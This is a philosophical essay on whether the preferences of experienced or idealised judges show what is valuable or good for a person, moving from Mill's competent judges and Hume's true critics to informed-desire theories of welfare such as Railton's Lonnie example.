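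In *Mill's Proof of the Principle of Utility*, Millgram argues that Mill's instrumentalism is incomplete without the decided preference of people who have experienced both pleasures. People sometimes get what they wanted and find it disappointing, and means-end reasoning alone can't explain what their mistake was. Nor can it settle which of two competing desires someone should act on. Bentham could answer that she should pursue the stronger pleasure, but Mill found this implausible because he did not believe that pleasures are all of one kind. Decided preference ranks the competing ends and gives a sense in which someone can be wrong about what she wants.

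The first half of Mill's proof moves from each person's desire to that person's good, and the second moves from there to the general happiness. According to Millgram, the two halves "do not in fact sit at all well together", and he blames an incoherence in the underlying theory of practical reasoning. The proof can conflict with the test of competent judges. For example, a man who has never heard an opera wants, for its own sake, to spend his evening drinking beer. On Millgram's reading, "desirable" at this point in the proof can only mean "desired", so beer is desirable for this man and opera isn't. But if nearly everyone who knows both prefers opera, then opera is more desirable according to the test. If the judges' preference is what makes opera more desirable, then other people's desires determine what is desirable for him, whereas in the proof his own desires did.

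The conflict is much milder on the evidential reading. The man's desire is some evidence that his evening will be worthwhile, and the judges, who have experienced both pleasures, have better evidence that another evening would be more worthwhile. Since Millgram thinks Mill's position is incoherent, he won't count the conflict against his interpretation. Saunders instead recommends asking, when a reading creates problems, whether Mill held the view at all. That seems the better policy here, because the comparison with pain favours the evidential reading anyway.

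The constitutive reading also has an awkward consequence when the vote is close. Suppose that 101 judges prefer opera to beer by 51 to 50, and two of the opera lovers die. Beer now leads by 50 to 49. If the judges' preference is evidence of which pleasure is better, then weak evidence has changed slightly. But if their preference makes a pleasure better, beer has become the better pleasure, although neither beer nor opera has changed. A defender of the constitutive reading could require near-unanimity instead of a bare majority, but then many pairs of pleasures would have no ranking.

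### Who gets onto the panel

Hauskeller's most serious charge is that Mill's argument is "blatantly circular". Mill tells us to find out which pleasures are higher by consulting competent judges. But when apparently competent people prefer the lower pleasures, he says that they have lost the capacity for the higher ones and so don't count. If the only evidence of this loss is that they prefer the lower pleasures, the remaining judges are bound to agree with Mill, because he has excluded everyone who disagrees.

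Mill's definition of a competent judge isn't circular, because it requires that the judge can still enjoy both pleasures, and an interviewer could check this without asking which one the judge prefers. She could play Mozart to a lapsed opera lover and see whether he enjoys it. If he does, and still calmly prefers beer, he should still count as a competent judge, and his preference should count against Mill. But Mill reports no such check. He says only that he believes people who devote themselves to the lower pleasures have already lost the capacity for the higher ones. He doesn't consider whether people who prefer the higher pleasures have lost the capacity for the lower ones.

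Checking only one side's capacity to enjoy both pleasures can reverse the result of Mill's test. Suppose 100 people have experienced both opera and evenings of beer on the sofa, and 40 now prefer opera while 60 prefer the sofa. An interviewer tests the 60 and finds that 45 can no longer enjoy opera. She removes them, and opera wins by 40 to 15. She then tests the 40 who prefer opera and finds that 30 have become too refined to enjoy an evening on the sofa. Mill's requirement of equal capacity justifies both exclusions, and with both groups removed, the sofa wins by 15 to 10.

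Alan Ryan, whom Crisp quotes, doubts that philosophers could pass the second test. He argues that a philosopher who is only a "half-hearted sensualist" can't appreciate a life of debauchery, just as a sensualist leafing through Hume can't appreciate philosophy. The traits that let someone enjoy one may keep him from enjoying the other. Crisp agrees that this is true of some people but sees no reason to think it true of everyone. He knows many philosophers who show every sign of enjoying physical pleasures, and whose judgement about the pleasures of philosophy he would trust. He is less sure about Mill, whose upbringing may have made him a half-hearted sensualist.

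Crisp's answer is probably enough for single pleasures. A philosopher who enjoys wine on Saturdays knows that pleasure. But Ryan was writing about a debauched *existence*, and Mill too claims that judges prefer one whole "manner of existence" to another. Hardly anyone has lived both lives, and no human has lived as a pig. Crisp says that humans eat, drink, sleep and play, so they have a better idea of a pig's life than a pig has of a human's. This gives humans some advantage over the pig, but it falls well short of the equal acquaintance that Mill requires.

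Crisp also wants judges to enjoy each pleasure "properly", a condition he admits is not in Mill's text. If you enjoy reading Hegel only because it reminds you of a beautiful lecturer, your opinion of Hegel's philosophy as a source of pleasure is worth little. That seems right, but the condition brings back some of the danger of circularity, because someone has to decide what counts as proper enjoyment. Anyone already convinced that beer is inferior may be quick to decide that people who prefer it to opera never enjoyed opera properly.

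### Do people have these preferences?

Some critics doubt that qualified people prefer what Mill says they do. Hauskeller asks the reader to compare a good performance of *The Magic Flute* with sex. People who enjoy both don't always choose the opera. Their choice depends on when they last had either, whether they have already paid for the tickets, and whether the chance will come again. Kristin Schaupp, whose objections Saunders sets out, doubts that people would give up chocolate for any amount of reading.

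Even a refusal to give up the higher pleasures may not show that they are superior. Hauskeller imagines that a fairy godmother offers him endless sexual pleasure if he never reads another book. He would refuse, but he would almost certainly also refuse to give up every bodily pleasure in return for every book ever written and the time to read them all, because he wants some of each. Similarly, Crisp would choose reading Jane Austen's complete works over any amount of gentle massage, but it seems rational to him to give up *Northanger Abbey* in return for a huge and varied supply of lower pleasures.

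One of Saunders's replies to these critics is that Mill wasn't trying to prove that people prefer poetry to the children's game of push-pin. Mill's opponents already believed that poetry was better but thought that a utilitarian couldn't say so, and Mill wanted to show that a utilitarian could. Saunders compares this to Judith Jarvis Thomson's defence of abortion, which grants that a foetus is a person and argues that abortion can still be permissible. This is a fair account of Mill's aim, but it doesn't help anyone who wants to learn from the panel which pleasures are better. That requires the judges to actually have the preference, and Mill himself asserts that they do.

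Saunders also denies that Mill ranks every higher pleasure above any amount of a lower one. The second condition states only what follows if judges refuse to trade at any rate, not that they usually refuse. In most cases quality and quantity both matter. Saunders uses the example of a committee comparing philosophers. The committee might reasonably rank Edmund Gettier, who published one very influential paper and nothing else of note, below someone with many papers that are each slightly less good, but no number of average undergraduate essays would outrank him. Similarly, a person can rationally choose cake over poetry when she is tired of poetry and would get much more pleasure from the cake. Saunders also holds that a pleasure is higher or lower only relative to another, so sex may well rank above opera if the judges prefer it.

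Saunders's account fits ordinary preferences much better than the interpretation Hauskeller attacks. It also avoids a difficulty that Crisp finds in Mill. Crisp may have to choose one evening between reading Hegel and drinking a gin and tonic. If philosophy is better than any amount of gin, he should read Hegel every evening for as long as he can enjoy it at all, whereas Saunders's account allows him to choose the gin.

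But this flexibility makes the judges' preferences harder to interpret. Saunders says that Mill's theory can accommodate whatever we choose between reading and chocolate. If a woman chooses an hour of cake over an hour of poetry, the cake may be the better pleasure, or it may be a worse pleasure that she expects to get more of. To find out which, an interviewer would have to ask her separately how much pleasure each gives, and Saunders admits that comparing a short, intense pleasure with a long, mild one is difficult even before considering their quality. Refusing to give up poetry for any amount of cake would settle the question, but such refusals seem to be rare, and they are mostly responses to hypothetical offers.

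Saunders's answer to the problem of variety is that the judges should choose between some poetry and some cake, with no option of having both. He suggests that Mill may have gone wrong in moving from single pleasures to whole ways of life, since a person who becomes a fool loses variety as well as intellect. Crisp thinks Mill's claim is most plausible for whole lives, because it is usually better to be a dissatisfied human than a satisfied pig, however long the pig lives. They may both be right. People do seem to have the strong preference when they compare whole lives, but we can learn little from it about whether reading is a better pleasure than eating.

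### How far to trust a majority

Crisp says it is reasonable to accept the majority's verdict because the majority is more likely to be right than the minority. Whether this is so depends on how reliable the individual judges are, a relation that the French mathematician the Marquis de Condorcet worked out in the eighteenth century. His calculation makes sense only on the evidential reading, because on the constitutive reading the judges cannot be wrong.

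Suppose that one of two pleasures really is better, and three judges vote independently, each with a probability of 0.6 of choosing it. All three choose it with probability 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.216. Exactly two of them do so with probability 3 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.432. So the majority is right with probability 0.648, a little more often than a single judge. The advantage grows with the size of the panel. For an odd number *n* of judges, each right with probability *p*, one adds up the probabilities of every result in which more than half are right:

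P(majority right) = Σ C(*n*, *k*) *p*^*k* (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *k*), for *k* from (*n* + 1)/2 to *n*

Here C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways of choosing *k* judges out of *n*. With 101 judges and *p* = 0.6, the majority is right about 98% of the time. If *p* falls to 0.4, so that each judge is wrong more often than right, the majority is right only about 2% of the time.

We cannot tell from the vote alone whether each judge is more likely to be right or wrong. Suppose 61 judges vote for opera and 40 for beer. Perhaps opera is better and each judge had a 0.6 chance of seeing this, or perhaps beer is better and each had only a 0.4 chance of seeing it. Either way, each judge votes for opera with probability 0.6, so a split of 61 to 40 is equally likely in both cases. The same is true of any other split, including a unanimous one, however many judges vote.

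Judges who only guessed would be right half the time, so for their accuracy to fall to 0.4 they would need a shared bias. Opera takes years to learn to appreciate and carries prestige, so people who have made the effort may overrate it. Beer works quickly and takes no effort to enjoy, so perhaps people overrate that instead. Mill assumes that experience and self-observation make judges more accurate than chance. This is plausible for many pairs of pleasures, but he needs grounds for it other than the judges' agreement.

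The calculation also assumes that the judges reach their verdicts independently. If all 101 had learned their tastes from one teacher and repeated his opinion, the panel would be right only as often as he was. Real judges are somewhere between independent and identical. The people who know opera best tend to have had similar schooling and to know one another, so a hundred of them may provide much less evidence than a hundred independent judges would.

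## Hume's good critics and experiments on trained taste

About a century before Mill, David Hume tried to work out in *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757) whose preferences should count in the arts. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume's Aesthetics*, he wrote the essay in some haste to lengthen a planned book, after he had withdrawn two other essays and his publisher told him that the rest was too slim to bind.

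Hume starts from two opinions that seem to conflict. One is that beauty is a feeling in the person contemplating a thing, not a quality of the thing. A belief can be false because it refers to something beyond itself, but a feeling doesn't, so if a thousand people feel differently about a poem, none of them is mistaken. The other is that some tastes are absurd. Hume says that ranking the minor poet John Ogilby with Milton is like saying that a molehill is as high as Tenerife.

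Hume tries to keep both opinions with a claim about human nature. Beauty is a feeling, but some qualities of objects are naturally suited to produce it in people whose faculties are in good order. A man with a fever doesn't trust his palate to judge flavours, and a reader's judgement of poetry can be impaired in a similar way. The reader's feeling is real, but it is a poor guide to what the poem is suited to make people feel.

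### Five marks and a wine cask

Hume says that a true judge has five marks:

1. Strong sense: she can grasp how the parts of a work fit together and how well it achieves its purpose.
2. Delicacy: she responds to qualities that are present only in small amounts or mixed with many others.
3. Practice: she knows the art well, and she goes through the particular work more than once, because a first reading is hurried and confused.
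4. Comparison: she has weighed works of different kinds and degrees of merit against one another. Someone who has heard only crude ballads can't tell how much praise a ballad deserves.
5. Freedom from prejudice: she ignores any friendship or quarrel with the author, and puts herself in the position of the audience for whom the author wrote.

This list is longer than Mill's, since Mill mainly requires judges to have experienced both pleasures and to be able to enjoy both. Hume thinks very few people have all five qualities, and that the "joint verdict" of those who do is the true standard of taste.

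Hume explains delicacy with a story from *Don Quixote*. Two of Sancho Panza's kinsmen taste a cask of wine that everyone expects to be excellent. Both call it good, but one notices a slight taste of leather and the other a slight taste of iron. The bystanders laugh at them. Then someone empties the cask and finds an old key on a leather thong at the bottom.

The key shows that the kinsmen had detected something real, and the bystanders can see this without first deciding who has the better taste in wine. But it doesn't show that a trace of leather makes wine worse. Windsor (2023) points out this gap in *Not Circular*, and it matters more in the arts than in wine tasting. A critic may notice a strained metaphor that other readers missed, and those readers may agree that it is there but like the poem just as much. Hume needs to show that the qualities the critic notices are the ones that make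 poems better or worse.

### The charge of circularity

Many critics have accused Hume of arguing in a circle. Windsor takes the standard statement of the charge from Peter Kivy:

1. Good works are the ones that good critics approve.
2. Good critics are the ones with the five marks.
3. Critics with the five marks are the ones who approve good works.

If we can find good critics only by checking whether they approve good works, we already need to know which works are good. This objection doesn't affect all of Hume's five marks of a good critic equally. We can find out whether a critic reasons well, or has a grudge against the author, without having any opinion about the book. Practice and comparison require only that she has studied enough works, including bad ones. Delicacy is harder to test because Hume describes it as a quick perception of beauty and deformity, and we apparently need to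 know what is beautiful to tell whether a critic perceives it.

Windsor replies that Hume has another way of finding good works, which commentators call the test of time. Homer pleased Athens and Rome two thousand years ago and still pleases Paris and London, despite every change of religion, government and language. Authority or prejudice can make a bad poet fashionable for a while, but foreigners and later generations see his faults plainly. We can observe this lasting admiration before we have identified any true judges. From the works that last, we can draw rough generalisations about the qualities that please people. Hume calls these generalisations rules of art. A person shows delicacy when she notices a small amount of one of these qualities that others have missed. Once she has done this often enough, we have reason to trust her about new works, including those for which nobody has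 a rule.

Suppose two visitors to the National Gallery in London disagree about which of two Caravaggios is better. One points out that in *The Supper at Emmaus* a disciple's receding hand is much too large. The other hadn't noticed this, but agrees that it is a fault in a painting of that kind. One such episode proves little, but Windsor thinks that if this keeps happening all afternoon, the second visitor should concede that the first has the more delicate taste. Windsor admits that a rule of art gives only a defeasible reason, since an oversized hand may be no fault in a cubist picture. Hume puts pleasure above the rules, and says that if the supposed faults in Ariosto's poetry pleased readers, they would not be faults.

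This seems to break the circle, but it makes Hume's argument depend heavily on the test of time. Caravaggio fell out of favour in the middle of the seventeenth century and didn't recover until the early twentieth, and historians usually credit the critic Roberto Longhi with his recovery. Windsor answers that the test requires only lasting and general approval, whoever starts it. But if critics produce the approval, it is weaker evidence that they were right. James Noxon raised a similar worry when he observed that works mostly survive because the people who care most about art preserve them. Windsor replies that a masterpiece has everyone's consent, so these people's opinions count no more than anyone else's. But they may still have decided which works everyone else got to see. Later readers could not judge a poem that its first readers threw away, just as the pollster could not question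 the people who left the choir in the third week.

Hume says everyone agrees that these five marks make someone a good critic, but Windsor doubts this. People who are too intoxicated to have much good sense may best appreciate some dance music, and the critic Clement Greenberg deliberately avoided studying a painting before he gave his verdict. Windsor suggests that Hume should give up the single universal standard and accept many "worlds" of shared taste, each with its own good critics. That is more believable, but it means that people outside the world of opera can learn rather little from its critics about what they should listen to.

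Hume had already allowed for some differences in taste that no standard can settle. A man's favourite author may be Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and Tacitus at fifty, and he is not mistaken at any of these ages. Critics with different characters, or from different periods and countries, can also disagree without either being at fault.

### Why care what the critics enjoy?

Jerrold Levinson thinks that even if Hume can identify his critics without circular reasoning, the real problem with the essay remains. Suppose a man is happy with the paintings of Thomas Kinkade, whose glowing cottages sold widely but won little respect from critics. The ideal critics (the modern name for Hume's true judges) prefer Caravaggio. This is a fact about what *they* enjoy, and the man may reasonably ask what it has to do with him.

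Levinson's answer appeals to the man's own interest in rewarding experiences. As Riggle summarises the view in *Levinson on the Aesthetic Ideal* (2013), a work's aesthetic value is roughly its capacity to give ideal critics experiences that are rewarding in themselves. Masterpieces are works that have stood the test of time, and ideal critics are people who can appreciate them fully. If these critics also value a less famous work, that is a sign that it offers similar rewards. On this view, the man should care about their verdicts because they point to something better than what he has now, and he should train his taste so that he can enjoy it.

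Levinson prefers to say that the critics track value, which is close to the evidential reading. A painting left in an attic for a century could have this value without any trained viewer seeing it, because it could still reward one who did. But this value is a capacity to produce a response, so it depends on what people can enjoy.

The answer works only if the Kinkade admirer would respond as the critics do after going through their training. Kieran (2008), in *Why Ideal Critics are Not Ideal*, argues that we are unlikely to know this reliably even about ourselves. Our appreciation of art depends on our character and personal history, and refining our taste changes that character. So the admirer has to predict the reactions of a person he has not yet become. The critics can tell him that they get more from Caravaggio than from Kinkade, but they may get much less from Kinkade than he does.

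### Oliver and the ideal critic

Riggle (2015), in *On the Aesthetic Ideal*, grants Levinson more but still objects. He imagines Oliver, who loves Proust, Radiohead and the painter Giorgio Morandi, and is fairly indifferent to Mozart and Monet. An ideal critic called Oscar offers to perfect Oliver's taste, which would give Oliver access to all the aesthetic value in the world. Oliver is tempted but also afraid of losing something.

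Levinson thought the danger was a loss of uniqueness, because ideal critics all prefer the same works. He replied that they would still have different histories, could choose freely among works of equal value, and would experience the same works differently. Riggle finds these replies weak. Levinson defines a person's aesthetic personality as the set of her aesthetic preferences, so critics with the same preferences have the same personality, even if their histories and experiences differ. Riggle also doubts that uniqueness matters here. If a woman is deciding whether to learn to appreciate Schubert's piano sonatas or Brahms's, learning that her aesthetic twin has chosen Schubert gives her no good reason to choose Brahms.

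On Riggle's account, Oliver fears losing works he loves. Radiohead's music may express how he would like to live, and if training weakened his attachment to it, he would lose part of himself, however many other people share his taste. Love also narrows people's interests. The American painter Charles Burchfield wrote that the countryside around his home was all the beauty he wished for and that he didn't envy Italians their skies. If everyone ought to seek the widest possible access to aesthetic value, Burchfield's devotion to that countryside distracted him from doing so.

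Perhaps an ideal critic could have such attachments too, but no one can love everything lovable, including Hemingway, ball gowns and death metal. The critic might instead imagine what it is like to love each of these, though Riggle suspects that people with strong attachments of their own are bad at this. He thinks the most promising answer is that the critic sets his attachments aside and admires each work for its merits, as a fair judge ignores her friendships. But he worries that appreciation without any personal attachment leaves out something essential to beauty, whereas impartial moral judgement does not obviously leave out anything essential to morality.

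Riggle admits that these arguments are not conclusive and that the ideal critic may be a good standard for settling disputes about artistic merit. But he argues that a good judge of merit may not be a good model for everyone's life. This matters for the step from informed preference to what is desirable, because even if the critics' joint verdict proved that Mozart is better than Radiohead, it wouldn't follow that Oliver ought to want Mozart more. Still, Oliver can't ignore the critics altogether. Riggle agrees that some attachments rest on poor perception or on ideals that aren't worth having, and Oliver may need a better judge to tell him which of his do.

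### Neither value nor response first

Hume explains beauty by starting from feelings. David Wiggins, in the essay "A Sensible Subjectivism?", keeps the connection between value and feeling but denies that either comes first. For example, we can't say what amusement is without mentioning that something strikes the amused person as funny, since people also laugh when tickled. Nor can we say what funny things have in common without mentioning amusement. So the funny is whatever merits amusement, and amusement is the response that funny things merit. Wiggins accepts that this is circular as a definition, because he wants to show how value and feeling are connected and doesn't claim to reduce one to the other.

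Whether this answers the Euthyphro question depends on whose responses we ask about. A joke's being funny can explain why a woman laughs at it, and she might have missed the joke if she had been tired. Likewise, a work's being good can explain why a critic or a panel of critics approves of it, but their approval doesn't make it good, and they can be wrong. To this extent Wiggins agrees with the evidential reading. But part of the reason anything counts as funny at all is that there are creatures who laugh. For human responses as a whole, Wiggins declines to give priority to either the responses or the qualities.

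Wiggins denies that this makes value arbitrary. *Wiggins on Ethical Objectivity and ‘Des Cannibales’* quotes a passage in which he considers whether the saying that man is the measure means we can simply stipulate what to say about someone's action. He calls that implausible. Even if morality is a human invention, he says, it doesn't follow that we can do this, or that any invented morality is as good as any other.

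The refusal to rank value and response is reasonable, but it leaves a practical difficulty. A triangle has equal sides exactly when it has equal angles, and we can check the sides with a ruler and the angles with a protractor. But we can detect funniness only through people who find things funny. Suppose two groups have trained their sense of humour for years and now laugh at different things. On Wiggins's view, they can keep giving each other reasons, and one group may come to see what it had been missing. But if they never converge, his view gives us no independent way to tell whether one group's training improved its taste and the other's only changed it.

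### What exposure does to taste

Psychologists have found that repeated exposure alone often makes people like a thing more, which they call the mere exposure effect. If this happens with art, Homer's long success is weaker evidence of his merit, because schools kept assigning his poems.

In *Gustave Caillebotte, French Impressionism, and Mere Exposure*, James Cutting (2003) looked for the effect by showing people pairs of similar Impressionist pictures and asking which they preferred. He estimated how often they might have seen each picture before by counting its appearances in books in Cornell University's library. Adults tended to prefer the pictures that appeared more often, but children did not. The correlation alone could mean that publishers reproduce the better pictures. But Cutting also showed students the less common pictures during a lecture course, and afterwards the usual preference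 for the common ones had disappeared. That would be hard to explain if the students had preferred the common pictures only because they were better.

Cutting's result shows that a canon can partly maintain itself, since fame leads to exposure and exposure leads to liking. This weakens the test of time, which assumes that lasting approval is a response to the works themselves. The result doesn't show, however, that the famous paintings are no better than the others.

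In *Mere Exposure to Bad Art* (2013), Aaron Meskin, Mark Phelan, Margaret Moore and Matthew Kieran asked whether the effect also holds for paintings that critics think poor. They showed students works by Kinkade and the Victorian painter John Everett Millais during a series of lectures, and later asked how much the students liked them. After repeated exposure, the students liked the Kinkades less, but their liking for the Millais paintings did not fall. So exposure doesn't raise liking indiscriminately. The fall in liking for the Kinkades fits Hume's remark that a florid and superficial kind of beauty pleases at first but soon palls.

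The students may have come to like Kinkade less because they learned to see how bad his paintings are, or because they grew tired of a very uniform style. An experiment with one pair of painters can't distinguish these explanations. The researchers also chose Kinkade because they already thought his work bad. If the students had come to like him more, a critic would probably have said that exposure had corrupted their taste. In either case the experiment would show only a change in liking, and calling that change an improvement requires a prior judgement about the paintings.

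In *Do More Expensive Wines Taste Better?*, Robin Goldstein and colleagues (2008) used more than 6,000 blind tastings to compare people who already had wine training with people who had none. On average, the untrained tasters liked the more expensive wines slightly less. The trained tasters showed no such tendency, and there were signs that they liked the expensive wines somewhat more. Because nobody knew the prices, the trained tasters can't simply have been showing off by praising expensive wines.

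This is some evidence that wine training goes with liking more expensive wine, though people who take wine courses may already have had unusual palates. It is much weaker evidence that the trained tasters are right. Experts' opinions help to set prices, so price isn't an independent measure of quality, and trained tasters may agree with it only because they have learned to like what other experts like. The study does give untrained drinkers a practical reason not to buy an expensive bottle just because experts enjoy it. Levinson could reply that an untrained drinker should get the training first. But if she then enjoyed the expensive bottle more, that wouldn't show whether training had helped her taste something better or had only taught her to like expensive wine.

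A better experiment on delicacy would be to put an iron key in some of the casks and see who notices. This would show who can taste iron, regardless of which wines they enjoy, but not whether a little iron spoils the wine.

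## Preference-satisfaction theories and the fully informed adviser

On a preference-satisfaction theory, a person's life goes well to the extent that he gets what he himself prefers. An admirer of Thomas Kinkade's cottage paintings can't complain that this theory judges what is good for him by what critics enjoy. The simplest version counts all his actual preferences, whatever they are for and however he came by them. Subjectivists hold that some things are good for us because of our attitudes to them. *A Hedonic Subjectivism* (Pallies 2025) gives the example of having a cat, which most subjectivists can agree is good for Pallies because he loves cats. A hedonist could also think the cat is good for him, since it gives him pleasure, and so could someone who thinks companionship is good for everybody, but only the subjectivist says that his loving cats is what makes it good.

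In preference-satisfaction theories, a preference is satisfied when what the person prefers happens, whether or not they feel satisfied. If a woman wants her brother to survive an operation, her preference is satisfied when he survives, even if she doesn't know it yet.

The main attraction of the theory is that a person's good cannot be alien to her. Suppose a philosopher lists things that are good for everyone, with friendship and knowledge at the top. A recluse has tried both, and neither moves her. It seems odd to say that her life would go better with more of them. Peter Railton gave the best-known statement of this thought in *Facts and Values* (1986). He found it intolerably alienating to suppose that something could be good for a person if it would not engage her even when she was rational and aware of it. Philosophers now call this the resonance constraint. The theory also explains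 why different things are good for different people, and it suits economists who treat choices as evidence of how well people are doing.

### Preferences that don't seem to help

The woman who wants to marry her unsuitable high school sweetheart is one problem for the theory, and other cases raise different ones. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit imagines meeting a stranger on a train. She tells him her ambitions and her fears about them, and by the end of the journey he strongly wants her to succeed. They never meet again. Years later, unknown to him, she succeeds. If getting what we want makes our lives go well, her success improved Parfit's life, which is very hard to believe. Replying that he had forgotten her by then doesn't solve the problem, because he might have gone on hoping she would succeed.

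One repair is to count only preferences about one's own life, which Parfit calls the Success Theory. He imagines a parent in exile who will never hear that his children's lives went badly, partly because of mistakes he made in raising them. Parfit thinks the Success Theory would count this as bad for the parent, since one of the things he wanted was to be a successful parent. But almost any wish for another person could include a wish to have helped, so it is difficult to say which preferences are about one's own life. A theory that counts every preference, however, makes self-sacrifice nearly impossible. It implies that a woman who gives a kidney to a stranger because she wants to more than anything has done the best she could for herself. Sobel notes that preference theorists usually exclude some desires to avoid this result, and that they have had trouble saying which.

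Parfit also raises a problem about adding preferences up. In his example, someone offers to addict you to a drug. You would wake every morning with an extremely strong desire for an injection, and you would always have a supply, but the injection would give you no pleasure. If every satisfied desire makes life better in proportion to its strength, the addiction would add 365 large benefits a year, yet hardly anyone would accept the offer. Parfit's solution is to ask which whole life the person would prefer, instead of summing her separate desires.

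The man who wants above everything to count passing cars resembles a well-known example in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), where John Rawls describes someone whose only pleasure is counting blades of grass in park squares and well-trimmed lawns. The grass-counter is intelligent and earns his living by solving mathematical problems. Rawls says that we would first look for another explanation, such as that the man is neurotic and counts grass to avoid people. But if he really enjoys nothing else, and nobody can change this, Rawls concludes that counting grass is good for him. Many readers have taken the example as a refutation of theories like Rawls's, although Rawls himself accepted this consequence.

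### Preferences that adapt to what is available

A preference can also be suspect because of how it formed. Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) is named after the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. Elster calls this adaptive preference formation, in which a person stops wanting what she can't have through a process she neither chooses nor notices. He distinguishes it from deliberately training oneself to want less, as a Stoic might, and from learning. Someone who moves to a city and learns to enjoy it will usually still know what she liked about it after she moves back to her village. If she always prefers whichever place she is in, her preferences have only adapted to her circumstances.

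Martha Nussbaum gives a more serious case in *Women and Human Development* (2000). Women in a desert area outside Mahabubnagar, in southern India, were severely malnourished and lacked a reliable supply of clean water. According to Nussbaum, they apparently felt no anger about this until a government programme encouraged them to think about their situation, after which they were much more discontented. If a life goes well to the extent that a person gets what she actually prefers, the programme at first made their lives worse, because it gave them new wants that were not yet satisfied. It seems far more plausible that their lives had been going badly all along.

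Nussbaum concludes that we should judge how people are doing partly by a list of things that every person should be able to do and be, such as living in good health, whether or not she asks for them. She doesn't think all adaptation is bad. Children who want to fly like birds give up the wish, and are probably better off without it. But the children, like the women, stopped wanting what they could not get, so we seem to need a view about which losses matter to separate the two cases. A preference theorist can't simply say that clean water is worth wanting and flying isn't.

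### Heathwood's defence of actual desires

Chris Heathwood thinks that philosophers have abandoned actual desires too quickly. In *The Problem of Defective Desires* (2005), he counts only what people want for its own sake, and he separates two questions that are confused in the hard cases: whether satisfying a desire is good in itself, and whether it is good once we include its effects. In the case of the sweetheart, suppose that marrying him satisfies a desire of strength 10. In the years that follow, the woman wants friends, quiet and affection but doesn't get them, and these frustrations come to 40. Marrying him was good for her in itself by 10, but bad for her overall by 30. The theory therefore yields the expected verdict without relying on what she would have preferred if she had known.

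The theory also needs no special provision for the pineapple that Sobel would love if he tasted it. Eating it would produce a desire for the taste and satisfy that desire at the same time, so the theory can say that eating it would be good for him even though he has no interest in it now.

Heathwood needs a further condition to handle Parfit's stranger. In *Desire Satisfactionism and Hedonism* (2006), he argues for a version of the desire theory on which a person benefits when she wants something and believes, at the same time, that she has it. Parfit never learns that the stranger succeeded, so her success does not benefit him. The drawback is that a husband whose wife secretly despises him is doing as well as one whose wife loves him, provided that both believe they have what they want. Heathwood accepts that this brings his theory close to hedonism, and argues that the best versions of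 the two may be the same.

Heathwood also accepts that the grass-counter's life could be going well for him. A life can be good for the person who lives it without being admirable, useful or interesting, and Heathwood suspects that we confuse these qualities when we judge the grass-counter's life. This answer is reasonable, and anyone who still resists it should probably try to say what the grass-counter is missing *from his own point of view*.

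Adaptive preferences seem to me a harder problem for Heathwood. He can say that the women outside Mahabubnagar would have had much better lives with clean water, because they would then have wanted it and had it. But he can't say that their hunger was bad for them in itself, except to the extent that they were averse to it. His theory also leaves no room for error about ends. People can be wrong about how to get what they want, and about what they will want next year, but if they want something now for its own sake, having it now is good for them to that extent. *Why We Need to Idealize Ethics* (2006) makes a similar objection to the view that whatever you disapprove of is wrong for you, which would mean that you are already as discerning as you could be and that reflection is superfluous.

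### What a better-informed self would want

The usual way to repair a preference-satisfaction theory is to replace actual preferences with informed ones. Sobel traces the idea to Mill's competent judges. Mill asked which of two pleasures is better and consulted people who knew both. His successors ask which of two lives is better for a particular person, so they consult that person as she would be if she knew both lives. They don't have to explain why other people's tastes should bear on what is good for her, but the adviser they consult is hypothetical.

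Sidgwick turned to informed desire because we often want things that prove to be "dust and ashes in the eating". In *The Methods of Ethics* he considered defining a man's good on the whole as what he would now desire if he accurately foresaw and fully imagined the consequences of every course open to him. He thought this definition might be acceptable, but that common sense takes a person's good to include a dictate of reason, which no description of his hypothetical desires contains. He therefore identified the good with what a person would desire if his desires were in harmony with reason. Most later theorists kept the foresight condition but dropped the dictate of reason.

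In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), Richard Brandt replaced foresight with a procedure he called cognitive psychotherapy. A person repeatedly brings the relevant facts to mind, vividly and at the right moments, without the influence of praise, blame or authority. A desire is rational if it would survive this. Suppose a man avoids dogs because one bit him when he was three. If he dwells often enough on how rarely dogs bite, his aversion will probably fade, which would show that it was irrational. Brandt also accepted that a desire isn't irrational if it would persist however often the person considered the facts. So his procedure might not remove a deeply rooted adaptive preference.

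Brandt eventually rejected desire as a measure of welfare because desires change over time. At six, his son wanted to celebrate his own fiftieth birthday on a roller coaster. Nobody planning for the son's whole life would give that wish much weight if he no longer had it at fifty. Brandt saw no satisfactory rule for deciding which desires, at which ages, should count.

The economist John Harsanyi wanted a standard for social policy that would leave each person the final authority on her own interests. In *Morality and the Theory of Rational Behaviour* (1977), he distinguished people's manifest preferences from their true preferences, which are those they would have if they knew all the relevant facts, reasoned with the greatest possible care, and were in a state of mind suited to rational choice. He thought that when we say someone wants something bad for him, we can only mean that it conflicts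 with what he prefers at a deeper level. He then excluded preferences based on sadism, envy, resentment and malice from the social calculation. Because he excluded them even when they are well informed, the exclusion needs a separate moral reason.

David Lewis's *Dispositional Theories of Value* (1989) gives an account of value in general. On this account, to value something is to desire to desire it, so an addict may desire his drug without valuing it. Something is a value if we would be disposed to value it under the fullest possible imaginative acquaintance with it. Moore had used a similar formula, "what we desire to desire", as his example of a definition that leaves the question of goodness open. Lewis could admit that his account fits our ordinary notion of value imperfectly, because he thought that perhaps nothing fits it perfectly and that the name "value" could go to the best candidate.

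### Lonnie and Lonnie-Plus

All these proposals have trouble with the fact that becoming informed changes what a person needs. A tourist lost in Lisbon would benefit from buying a map, but her fully informed self would know every street and would not want one. If we define the tourist's good as what her informed self wants to have, it follows that a map would not be good for her.

Railton's answer, in *Moral Realism* (1986), is to make the informed self an adviser. His example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels miserable in a foreign country and craves a tall glass of milk, because it is familiar and he thinks that it will settle his stomach. He is in fact dehydrated, and milk is hard to digest and would make him worse. Clear fluids would help. The account works in three stages:

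1. Begin with Lonnie as he is, with his body, his tastes, his history and his present circumstances.
2. Give him complete factual knowledge of all these and of how the world works, together with unlimited powers of imagination and no errors in reasoning from means to ends. Call the result Lonnie-Plus.
3. Ask what Lonnie-Plus would want Lonnie to want, if he were about to find himself in Lonnie's place.

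Lonnie-Plus isn't thirsty and doesn't want anything to drink. But he knows how bad Lonnie will feel after the milk and how little Lonnie will like the taste of clear fluids, and he would want Lonnie to want the clear fluids. So clear fluids are good for Lonnie. In the same way, the tourist's adviser would want her to want a map.

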